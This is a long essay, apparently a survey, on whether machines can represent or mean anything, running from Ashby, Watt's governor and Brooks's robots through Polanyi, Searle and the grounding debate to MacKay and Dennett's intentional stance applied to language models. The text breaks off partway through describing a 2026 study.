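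Ashby proposed that animals adapt in the same way, and began with *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature. The biologist Herbert Jennings had sent a stream of coloured grains at one. At first it carried on as normal. Then it bent aside, briefly reversed the current of water bringing the grains, and contracted into its tube. When it came out and met the grains again, it contracted at once, without the earlier steps. Eventually it broke loose and swam away. This behaviour closely resembles the homeostat's, though Ashby had to assume that *Stentor* contains something that works like the switches.

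Ashby pointed out that a person who wants to stabilise an ordinary system of a thousand variables must adjust at least a thousand settings correctly, whereas an ultrastable system, which searches for stable settings at random, needs only about six specifications. But the search can be slow. Suppose that half of all settings are stable for one unit, and that each further unit halves the proportion. A random search would then take 2 attempts on average with one unit, 16 with four, and about a million with twenty. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a light-seeking homeostat and found that it took longer to settle as he added units.

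The machine also kept no record of which settings had worked. When Ashby reversed the single unit's connection a second time, he restored the original wiring, for which the original setting had been right. But the switch still had to step forward until it happened on another value that worked.

### The angle of the governor's arms

Tortoises and homeostats show what machines can do, but a defender of representations can always reply that these machines contained them. In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to rule out this reply with an older device, the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine.

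Watt needed the engine's flywheel to turn at a constant speed even when the engine's load or the boiler's heat varied. Van Gelder first imagined how a programmer might do it. A computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change and how far to move the valve, then move the valve and start again. This device uses representations, since each step passes a number to the next that stands for a speed, a pressure or an adjustment.

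Watt's own governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve as they rise. If the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

Van Gelder gave an equation for the arms:

*d*²*θ*/*dt*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* (*dθ*/*dt*)

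The left-hand side is the acceleration of *θ*, the angle between the arms and the vertical. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where *ω* is the speed of the engine and *n* is the gearing constant between engine and spindle. The second is the pull of gravity, *g*, on arms of length *l*. The third is friction at the hinges, which grows with how fast the angle changes and keeps the arms from swinging for ever.

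When the arms are steady, the acceleration and the friction are both zero, and the other two terms must balance. For arms that have swung outwards, this gives

cos *θ* = *g* / (*l*(*nω*)²)

If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns once a second, the arms settle at an angle of about 60 degrees. At 1.2 turns a second, they settle at about 70 degrees. Because the angle varies with the speed, it may seem to represent the speed, as a speedometer needle does.

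Van Gelder thought this conclusion was a mistake. Ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations, so the idea adds nothing to them. A correlation between the arms' angle and the speed would not be enough to make one represent the other. The correlation is also poor, because 60 degrees goes with one turn a second only once everything has settled. Whenever the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, although they are already moving the valve.

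Van Gelder considered his fourth reason the deepest. The equation treats *ω* as given, but in a working engine the speed depends on the valve and the valve depends on *θ*, so angle and speed continuously affect each other. He concluded that "the notion of representation is just the wrong sort of conceptual tool" for this relationship, and that the right tool is equations describing how the two quantities change together. He proposed the governor as a model for how minds might work.

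### Bechtel's reply

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answered that the angle does stand in for the speed. On his account, representation requires three things: something represented, a state that represents it, and a user that acts on that state because of the information it carries. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the arms' angle and the valve. Because the flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into a form the valve linkage could use, and anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start by pointing this out.

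Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough for representation, so his appeal to a user also answers van Gelder's worry about correlation. The angle trails behind the speed and so partly misrepresents it, but representations are often slightly out of date. Mutual influence between the angle and the speed doesn't rule out representation either. A speedometer illustrates Bechtel's argument. A driver who watches the needle and eases off the accelerator changes the speed it shows, but the needle still shows the speed.

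Van Gelder's point about explanation is harder to dismiss. Suppose the belt that turns the spindle slips, so that the arms drop while the engine is racing, and the valve opens when it should close. A slipping belt amounts to a smaller *n*, so the equation predicts the accident without the natural description of the arms as wrong about the engine's speed. That description identifies what has gone wrong only for someone who already takes the arms to represent the engine's speed and not the spindle's. Bechtel takes them this way partly because of what Watt built them for, which leaves open whether the angle represents anything independently of Watt's purposes.

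The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Van Gelder and his colleague Robert Port wrote that dynamical models "allow plenty of room for representation", and Bechtel suspected that they were really objecting to more elaborate representations, such as concepts and sentence-like symbols, which a governor works without.

### Brooks's robots

From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned a similar idea into a way of building robots. Robots of the time typically used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a route through the model and only then moved. In "A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot" (1986), Brooks proposed layers of control that each connect sensing to action. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. Higher layers can override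 lower ones, but the lower ones keep working if a higher one fails. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, the philosopher Margaret Boden finds the same scheme in Walter's notes, where obstacle avoidance takes priority over the response to light. She counts Brooks and Valentino Braitenberg, known for his imaginary vehicles, among several later builders of biologically based robots.

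Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices. One part of its control system drove it until it faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to reach when its controller detected that the wheels had stopped. A robot that can look at the can again has little need to store a description of it. In "Intelligence Without Representation" (1991), Brooks argued that for simple intelligence it is better to use the world as its own model.

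Bechtel's reply would apply here too, since the stopped wheels carried information that the arm used. Still, Brooks showed that a robot can do useful work in an untidy office without a central model of the office. But his method depends on the robot being able to sense the relevant parts of its surroundings when it acts.

### Things that are absent or merely possible

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio (1994) called some problems "representation-hungry". Bechtel gives long-range planning as an example, because the agent must take into account things that are not present. A governor never has this problem, because it is always attached to its engine. If someone switches off the lamp that a tortoise is approaching, the tortoise goes back to travelling in loops, as it would if there had never been a lamp.

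The absence of a thing does not by itself show that a system must represent it, because things that are gone can leave effects behind. Walter's tortoises went on turning and pushing for a moment after they had cleared an obstacle, and *Stentor* contracted sooner the second time. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, builds a general account of memory on cases like these. Fungal networks, for instance, regrow towards places where they previously found resources, even after a change of position. On this account, memory is a lasting change in an organism that alters its later behaviour in ways that help to keep it alive. The lasting bend in a branch is not memory, because it does nothing to regulate the tree.

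Critics object that such a change still stands in for the missing food. Šekrst answers that a change in structure can bias later growth even if no component corresponds to a model of the world. This is plausible where past events have already biased the organism in a useful direction, but it does less to explain behaviour aimed at events that have never happened.

Suppose a driver hears at ten o'clock that a bridge will close at noon, and sets off early. The closure has not happened yet, so it cannot have left a trace, but the announcement is a present stimulus that a machine could learn to respond to. Boden describes a learning circuit of Walter's that could make a tortoise approach when a whistle sounded, after the whistle had been repeatedly paired with a light. But in a town with 20 bridges, any of which could close at any hour, a machine would need 480 separate responses to cover every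 single closure possible in a day, and more than 100,000 to cover every pair. A driver who knows the road layout can work out a detour for a combination that has never come up. A list of trained responses therefore soon becomes a poor solution, though this does not prove that representation is the only one that would work.

Ashby's method has a different problem. The homeostat could reject a bad setting only by trying it and letting a magnet move past its limit. Ashby saw that in a living thing the limit that triggers a change must lie well inside the limit that kills. This kind of trial and error works when mistakes build up gradually, as with a rolling aeroplane, but at the edge of a cliff the first wrong setting destroys the machine. To avoid the edge without first falling, the machine needs something other than the fall to change its behaviour. Evolution or a designer might supply a fixed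 aversion to edges. For a danger that neither has provided for, the obvious candidate is an internal state that represents what would happen.

Bechtel allows that many tasks thought to need such higher-level representations may turn out not to, and credits van Gelder's side with making researchers check. Around 1990, in Brooks's own laboratory, Maja Matarić built a robot called Toto that could return to places it had visited but could no longer sense. Like its predecessors, Toto had no central planner. But as it followed the walls, it stored the landmarks it passed and the connections between them, and it used these to find its way back. The stored landmarks stood for places out of range, Toto used them that way, and they could be wrong. If someone blocked a corridor while Toto was elsewhere, it could set off along a route that no longer existed.

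## The view that a machine's meanings belong to its makers and users

Some philosophers hold that all the meaning in a machine comes from people. Toto's map could be wrong about a corridor, but on their view its stored landmarks have only borrowed meaning, because Maja Matarić decided what the robot would treat as a landmark and could read the map. They would say that if everyone who understood the robot disappeared, it would still find its way around, but nothing inside it would be about anything.

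### Polanyi's semantic function

On 27 October 1949, the philosophy department at the University of Manchester held a seminar on the mind and the computing machine. Those present included Alan Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, two brain scientists, and Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had moved to social studies the year before. In his notes for the seminar, first published in *Michael Polanyi* (Blum, 2010), Polanyi treated a computing machine as equivalent to a formal system, which handles symbols according to exact rules. On this view, no machine could do anything that lies beyond every formal system.

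Polanyi based his argument for a difference between minds and machines on recent results in logic. Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent formal language can contain a word like "true" that applies to its own sentences. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent system of arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and that we can see that such a statement is true by reflecting on the proof, and then add it as a new axiom. Polanyi argued that this reflection can go on for ever and that only a mind can do it.

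Someone, possibly Turing, wrote objections on Polanyi's notes. In response to Polanyi's claim that our minds are not bound by the limits of formal languages, they wrote, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Newman objected at the seminar that Gödel's extra statements follow from a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. These are good objections. Tarski's theorem limits what a language can express about itself, but a machine can use a second language to describe the first, as logicians do.

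Polanyi had a better argument, which he took from Kant. A rule does not settle which cases fall under it, and if we add a second rule to settle that, we face the same problem with the second rule. Polanyi cited attempts in France and Switzerland to make judges apply the law strictly, which failed because a body of interpretation grew up around the codes anyway. The minutes of the seminar, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record him placing what he called the semantic function "outside the formalisable system".

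Polanyi explained the phrase "semantic functions" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Symbols on paper amount to a deduction only if someone knows what they mean, understands the axioms as asserting something and accepts the proof as demonstrating something. These acts are the semantic functions, and a person performs them with the help of the formal system. Polanyi allowed that formal methods can reduce the number of such acts, but thought it nonsensical to try to eliminate them.

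Kant's regress shows that applying rules cannot always consist in consulting further rules, so at some point something must respond correctly without consulting one. But it does not follow that a person must do this, since a thermostat's contacts close at 19 degrees without consulting any rule.

At the seminar, Polanyi also argued that "a machine is fully specifiable, while a mind is not". Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet, and that nobody could discover even a simple machine's programme from outside. Later developments support Turing on this point. In *The Rise of the Machine*, Lowney (2026) recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers could never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can set out as explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, using neural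 networks that learned much of the skill from examples.

*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives a general account of how things acquire meaning. It describes someone using a stick to feel their way in the dark. At first they notice jerks against the palm. With practice they stop attending to the jerks and attend from them to the object the stick is touching, which becomes what the jerks mean. A physiologist who mapped everything happening in a man's eyes and brain as he looked at something would not see what the man sees, because the physiologist would be looking at the events through which the man sees.

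Polanyi applied the same idea to a watch. Its parts are meaningless in themselves, and understanding them requires knowing what the watch is for. The laws of physics do not determine that purpose, just as the chemistry of printer's ink does not determine the contents of a book. In *Personal Knowledge*, he wrote that "a machine is a machine only for someone who relies on it". He also refused to ascribe thought to a machine, however perfectly it reproduced the outward actions of a thinking being.

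Polanyi's example of the physiologist makes this refusal harder to defend. If someone can examine a working brain in full and miss what its activity means to its owner, then failing to find meaning in a machine's circuits is not good evidence that there is none. Polanyi can still argue that we know a mind only by entering into the life of a body like our own. That may be how we recognise minds, but something could still have a mind that we fail to recognise.

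### Mays and the pianola

Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had attended the seminar, argued against Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing had proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with whether a computer could do well in an imitation game, in which it answers questions and tries to pass for a human.

Turing wrote that digital computers could very closely mimic a human computer, meaning a person who did calculations. Mays argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1952) that Turing was entitled to claim only that the machine's behaviour resembled the person's, because mimicking means imitating on purpose. To set up the machine, someone asks the human computer how he adds and multiplies, translates the answer into a string of ones and zeros, and puts the string into the machine. Another machine might do this work, but somebody would have had to program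 that machine too. Crediting the computer with mimicry would be like crediting a pianola, a piano that plays itself from a punched paper roll, with mimicking a pianist.

Mays also objected to Turing's vocabulary. Turing had described machines as making decisions, doing homework, receiving rewards and punishments, and deliberately introducing mistakes. He had redefined "thinking" in terms of the game but left these other words with their usual meanings, which refer to private experience. Mays wondered whether punishing the machine meant anything more than switching its power off and on. He worried that readers would read feelings into the machine and then believe they had found them in its circuits. The warning is still useful, because "reward" in machine learning is a number that a training program uses to adjust a network. It is less useful as an argument that machines lack experiences,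 since a neutral vocabulary would not mention experiences even if machines had them. The physicist Donald MacKay held that descriptions in both vocabularies could be true of the same machine.

Mays thought it mattered how a machine reached its answer. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the racing page has not shown any judgement. A logical machine sorts combinations of symbols and eliminates the inconsistent ones. In Mays's view it thinks "only by proxy", because the result "remains a meaningless array of marks" until a person translates it back into what the symbols refer to.

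The pianola is a good comparison for a machine that only replays what someone put into it, but not for a trained network. The roll fixes each note in advance, and whoever punched it could have said what each hole was for. Nobody chose a network's activations this way. One can still trace their causes back to people, as Mays did, but those people did not give the activations meanings.

At the seminar, Turing suggested that purpose was "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". Blum quotes Mays's comment, written half a century later, that such a device has a purpose only because a human programmed it in. But the source of a purpose does not determine whose purpose it is. If a girl wants to win at chess only because her father taught her to care about it, the wish is still hers.

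### Jonas on serving an end and having one

If causal origin does not explain why the girl has a purpose and the pianola has none, we need another explanation. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed one in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), which criticised the account of purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. He accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking a ship, but it has no purpose of its own.

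In the cybernetic account, purposive behaviour required only a receptor, an effector and a feedback link between them. Jonas argued that this leaves out what makes an animal use its senses and limbs. A fox that sees a rabbit does not chase it unless it is hungry, and hunger is not a combination of seeing and running. He traced this motivation to metabolism. An organism must keep taking in and replacing material to exist, so it has something at stake in what it does, whereas a feedback machine continues to exist when switched off.

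Grey Walter's tortoises are a useful test of Jonas's distinction because they too seemed to get hungry. But Walter could recharge a tortoise a week after it ran down and it would be the same tortoise, whereas feeding cannot revive a mouse that has starved to death. The distinction therefore identifies a real difference between these machines and animals, regardless of how intelligent either is.

It is less clear that this difference explains concern. Bacteria also have to metabolise or die, and it is doubtful that anything matters to them. Jonas attributed some rudimentary inwardness to all living things, but a critic can accept his point about metabolism without accepting this.

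His argument also allows for representations in machines. A torpedo might steer by an internal state that stands for the ship's position, and miss because that state was wrong, without caring whether it hit anything.

### Searle's Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call the incoming symbols questions and the outgoing ones answers, and the rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

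He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Programs consist of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. Minds have contents, so their states are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough to produce contents.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room is meant to support the third step. Mays had only asserted that symbols remain meaningless until someone interprets them, whereas Searle asked readers to imagine taking the machine's place and check whether the symbols meant anything to them. He concluded that whatever aboutness computers seem to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He also rejected John McCarthy's example of a thermostat with beliefs, and thought that a theory of mind which credits thermostats with beliefs has failed at the start.

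According to the systems reply, Searle in the room is only a component, like a computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and the scraps of paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still not understand Chinese.

Searle's answer assumes that the man would understand whatever a process inside him understood. Suppose the man memorised a strong chess program written in symbols he could not read, and worked through it step by step. The process would choose excellent moves, though he might not know that he was playing chess. The process can therefore be skilled at chess when the man is not, and Searle needs a reason why the same could not be true of understanding.

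The example also relies on our ability to imagine the work. A language model with a hundred billion parameters performs roughly two hundred billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than six thousand years to produce the first word of his reply. It is hard to have a reliable intuition about what such a process would understand.

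According to the robot reply, the room lacks contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols could come to stand for the things it saw and handled. Searle observed that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbol manipulation is not enough by itself. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had tried only one kind of causal connection, which runs through a man shuffling symbols, and that other kinds might still give the symbols content.

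### Two claims about meaning

Searle's thought experiment tests whether the symbols mean anything to the man who handles them. Searle goes further when he concludes that a computer's states have no content of their own, only the meaning that programmers and users read into them. A machine's states might have content of their own even if that content means nothing to the machine.

A person wearing prism glasses knows nothing about the early stages of his own visual processing, and they do not mean anything to him in the way a sentence does. Most cognitive scientists nevertheless treat those stages as representing the scene, in this case inaccurately. If they are right, a state can have content that nobody is aware of or interprets.

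Mays's phrase "meaningless array of marks" implies that there is no content in the machine. Jonas's argument supports only the claim that nothing matters to the machine or has meaning for it. Evidence that a state of the machine tracks a ship and can misrepresent it would count against Mays's claim but not against Jonas's argument.

### The octopus and the dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set aside the question of understanding and asked how a machine's symbols could be about anything without a human interpreter. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more symbols, never to an actual horse or river. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and he thought it could be solved.

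Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one speaker. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can reply with something like "Cool idea", and she will find this sensible. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

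Bender and Koller (2020) defined meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that nothing could learn this relation from form alone. They also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a message asking for help against an attacking bear, and it gave no useful advice.

Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the example now looks wrong as a prediction. These models have learned from far more than two people's telegrams, and many have also trained on images. But Bender and Koller's argument about meaning does not depend on the bear example. The frightened woman could still be the one who turns the octopus's signals into advice, just as she turned "Cool idea" into praise.

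### How training might tie a state to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière named the "vector grounding problem", the version of Harnad's problem that arises for neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. They distinguished five things that researchers call grounding. A representation may be connected to what it refers to, to perception and movement, to other words, to the shared usage of a group of speakers, or to a store of knowledge. They argued that the first connection is the one that matters for this problem.

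When the paper appeared in a journal in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière restated its two conditions in a post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected that state because it carried that information.

Text can satisfy the condition about information because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people also learned about uranium from books. For the condition about selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes chatbots more accurate and helpful. Suppose this training favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. An internal state that helps produce the right answer survives because it matches a fact about Australia, not merely one about which words occur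 together, so the state would be wrong if Australia moved its capital.

The case for content is weaker when people decide which answers count as accurate, as they often do. If every rater believed that Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favour "Sydney", which suggests that training selects for agreement with the raters. The case is stronger where accuracy depends on the world or a formal rule, as when a training program runs the model's code to see whether it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough for content in a narrow domain such as the legal moves of a board game, where tracking the board helps with the prediction.

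Applied to the robot reply, Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's internal states to have meaning. A language model that passes commands to a separate controller does not gain new contents just because the controller moves an arm. This is roughly Searle's situation inside the robot. But they single out newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, in which training links images, movements and success at a task. Some internal states in these systems survive training because they help the robot achieve the right result.

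### Whether network states are like ink marks

Ink marks are arbitrary, since any squiggle could have stood for "three". Symbols in many older programs are also arbitrary, because a programmer decided what each one stood for. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tested whether the units of a trained network are equally arbitrary.

Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one per digit, and then shuffled the units so that their order did not show which digit each one stood for. For each network, Lässig made a table of how similar the incoming connections were for every pair of output units. Lässig averaged the tables from five networks with known labels and compared the result with each test network's table under all 3,628,800 possible orderings of its units. The best match identified every unit correctly in networks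 trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off some units during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38 per cent of units correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

The unit for "three" therefore has a particular place in a pattern of relations, and in the dropout networks no other unit could replace it without disturbing the pattern. This does distinguish it from ink. However, Lässig needed networks whose labels were already known, and people had labelled the training images. The experiment shows that the structure narrows the possible interpretations, but not that the structure alone makes the unit about threes.

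### Objections to grounding

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is the link to things in the world, but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on the 2026 post, rejected the whole approach. He argued that meaning enters a model from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs. In his view, a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and adding more causes does not change this in principle.

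His point about targets would wrongly imply that a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is borrowed from the shepherd, since shepherds bred sheepdogs for their skill at herding and so set the standard of success. His thermometer example is a better objection to the claim that machines understand than to the claim that their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière make only the claim about content, and they state that having such states does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

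Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that people also tune the settings of an ordinary industrial feedback controller because those settings guide successful behaviour. By this reasoning, a thermostat's strip might qualify too, since engineers chose it because its curve carries information about temperature. Defenders of the account must either accept that very simple devices have very simple contents or add a condition.

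*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) criticises Coelho Mollo and Millière's position for not treating grounding as evidence of understanding, and asks what grounding then achieves. But even without understanding, content could explain why a model makes a particular mistake and help predict what will happen when a researcher alters one of its internal states.

It is harder to investigate whether any of this content means something to the machine, partly because it is not obvious what the machine is. Many language-model agents combine one or more models with a stored memory, a search tool and a program that runs code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the underlying model, to one of the modules, or to the whole system while it runs. Jonas did not face this problem with animals, because an organism maintains its own boundary by staying alive.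 An agent's developers can replace its model and later its memory, and nothing in the agent's own activity settles whether it is still the same agent.

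## The view that mechanical and mental descriptions are both true

The physicist Donald MacKay (1953), in *From Mechanism to Mind*, held that a complete mechanical account of a thinking being can be true alongside an account in terms of its thoughts. He was answering people who laughed at the suggestion that a mass of radio valves could fall in love. He pointed out that when a human being falls in love, the person does so, not the nerve cells in the person's skull. On his view, a box of valves should be compared with what a surgeon sees on the operating table, and a person with whatever personality the valves support.

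MacKay first gave the paper as a lecture in London in November 1952. He called his imagined machines artefacts because "machine" had come to mean something that carries out its designer's purposes and, more or less by definition, has no purposes of its own.

### Specifying a test and specifying a machine

People who wanted to protect human dignity often looked for something that no machine could do. MacKay thought this search was bound to fail, because anyone who specifies exactly what a machine would have to do to pass a test has, in principle, specified a mechanism that passes it. Suppose a critic says that a real thinker changes its plans after a failure. The critic has to define "failure" and "change of plan" before this can be a test, and an engineer can then design a machine that meets those definitions.

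MacKay meant this to cover tests of a machine's internal activity as well as its outward behaviour. He did not conclude that an artefact which passed every test would have a mind. His verdict on whether such an artefact could be fully human was "Not proven". He thought any barrier lay in our psychological knowledge, because we may never understand human personality well enough to list everything an artefact still lacks.

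The words "in principle" allow for machines that nobody could build. For example, a machine could pass the exact test of playing perfect chess by tracing every possible game to its end, but there are far too many games for any real machine to do this.

### The word-printing machine

The calculating machines of the time were deterministic, so two identical machines given the same information would always do the same thing. MacKay suggested that a designer who wanted something more like an imaginative person could start with a machine that acted at random and gradually bring it under control.

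He imagined a typewriter with 5,000 keys, one for each word in its vocabulary, and a mechanism that struck them at random, producing a meaningless jumble. He then supposed that the machine could use stored information to weight the chance of each word according to the words it had just printed, so that after "eaten my" words for food would become more likely.

"Lunch" would follow "eaten my" once in 5,000 attempts if every word were equally likely. If the machine gave "lunch" 400 times the weight of every other word, the chance would rise to 400 in 5,399, or about 7 per cent.

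MacKay saw that supplying these weights by hand would take an enormous amount of work. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, a separate weight for every word after every pair of words would mean 125 billion numbers. He therefore proposed that the machine learn them itself, by a process he compared to natural selection. Signals indicating whether its current output made sense would make successful sequences more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The simplest source of these signals was a person who sat beside the machine and corrected it as one would a child, but he thought a machine could also extract its own corrective signals from enough ordinary English text. If it also received information from its surroundings, its sentences could become relevant as well as meaningful.

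Language models work in much the same way. They assign a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, given what came before, and usually choose partly at random. Their training likewise draws on text and, often, on human judgements.

MacKay's machine differs from a language model in how the preceding words determine the chances of the next word. MacKay said only that his machine would refer to stored information. If it stored separate weights for every preceding sequence, looking back three words instead of two would raise the number of weights from 125 billion to 625 trillion. Most of those three-word sequences would never occur in the text it learned from, so it would have no information about what follows them. A neural network instead calculates the chances, using the same parameters whatever the preceding words are. A correction after "eaten my" changes parameters that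 also affect what follows "swallowed her", which helps a language model continue a sentence that nobody has written before.

### Algebra and ink

MacKay argued that physical and mental descriptions of a human action can each be complete in their own terms, and that confusion comes from mixing them. Similarly, a chemist could fully describe the ink in a written equation, *x* + 3 = 5, down to the position and composition of every speck, without mentioning that *x* is 2.

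Therefore, even if physiologists found a physical cause for every movement of a man's arm, he might still have decided to move it. MacKay objected to the phrase "nothing but", as in the claim that the mind is nothing but a by-product of mechanism. He accepted that a mechanical account might cover everything an observer could observe, but denied that it would therefore exclude other accounts.

In the discussion of the lecture, C. D. Curling asked how to decide between complementary descriptions. MacKay agreed that the real problem was to distinguish complementary statements from contradictory ones, and expected progress to be gradual. A partial test is that the two descriptions must agree about what will happen. If "the thermostat wants the room warmer" implies that the furnace will light, and the circuit diagram shows that the contacts cannot close, at least one description is wrong.

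The ink example shows that a mental description could be true of a machine with a complete mechanical explanation, but not that one is true of any particular machine. Spilled ink also has a complete physical description, yet it contains no algebra. The example is also awkward for MacKay because the algebra is there only for people who can read it, which is what Polanyi and Mays said about the meanings in machines. He needed to explain how a signal could mean something to the artefact itself.

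### Meaning as a spread of probabilities

MacKay had already sketched such an account in *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, the abstract of a paper he presented in November 1950. He proposed that, for a machine that works by probabilities, a "probability-spectrum" over its possible responses represents the meaning of an incoming signal.

When all is quiet, a household robot might have a 90 per cent chance of carrying on sweeping, a 5 per cent chance of going to the front door and a 5 per cent chance of going to the kitchen. When the doorbell rings, the chances might become 10, 85 and 5 per cent. MacKay proposes that this new set of chances is what the bell means to the robot. A knock that produced the same chances would have the same meaning, even though it sounds different.

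Some responses are internal. The robot might stay where it is but alter its representation of "that which is the case", for example by recording that somebody is at the door. MacKay thought this kind of response distinguished recognising something from merely receiving a signal.

The bell can have this kind of meaning without a human reader. But a spread of probabilities cannot be false. If the wind rings the bell, the robot's probabilities change just as they would for a visitor, and only its record that somebody is there is wrong. The possibility of error therefore depends on the internal record, and something must make that record about visitors and not just about the bell. MacKay's spread of probabilities does not do this, because it is the same in both cases.

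### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) added a test that MacKay's version of the idea that both descriptions are true had lacked. He asked how well the mental description predicts behaviour.

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as it was meant to, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For instance, we might predict that a chess computer will leave our knight alone because it knows that taking the knight would lose it a rook.

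Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thought that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) understates this claim by presenting the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a thing's real nature.

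Dennett illustrated this with Martians who can predict human behaviour by physics alone. A woman learns on the telephone that her husband is coming home early and bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. Unless the Martian also thinks in terms of beliefs and desires, the eavesdropper's success will look like magic. Dennett concluded that the Martian would be missing a real pattern.

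One worry is that the strategy works on everything. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so ascribing beliefs to it gives us no new predictions.

Thermostats are harder to exclude, and Dennett allowed them beliefs of a very thin kind. The same device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment, so its internal states are barely about heat. He then imagined giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the same internal organisation could do fewer other jobs, and its states become more definitely about the temperature of a room.

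In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett added the useful condition that an ascribed goal should unite behaviour that has no single mechanical explanation. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli. A physiologist would probably find no feature that all these episodes share and other behaviour lacks, but they share the goal of finding food. A thermostat's actions already have a single mechanical explanation, so ascribing a goal to it does not meet the condition.

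On Dennett's view, we can ascribe beliefs to a system before we find representations in it. We first find that the intentional stance works and then try to interpret some of the system's internal states as representations. These states are representations because of their role in regulating the system's behaviour.

### Applying the stance to language models

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked the model 16 separate questions. Three were about how likely the answer was to be yes, and thirteen called for a decision,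 such as whether to test the patient.

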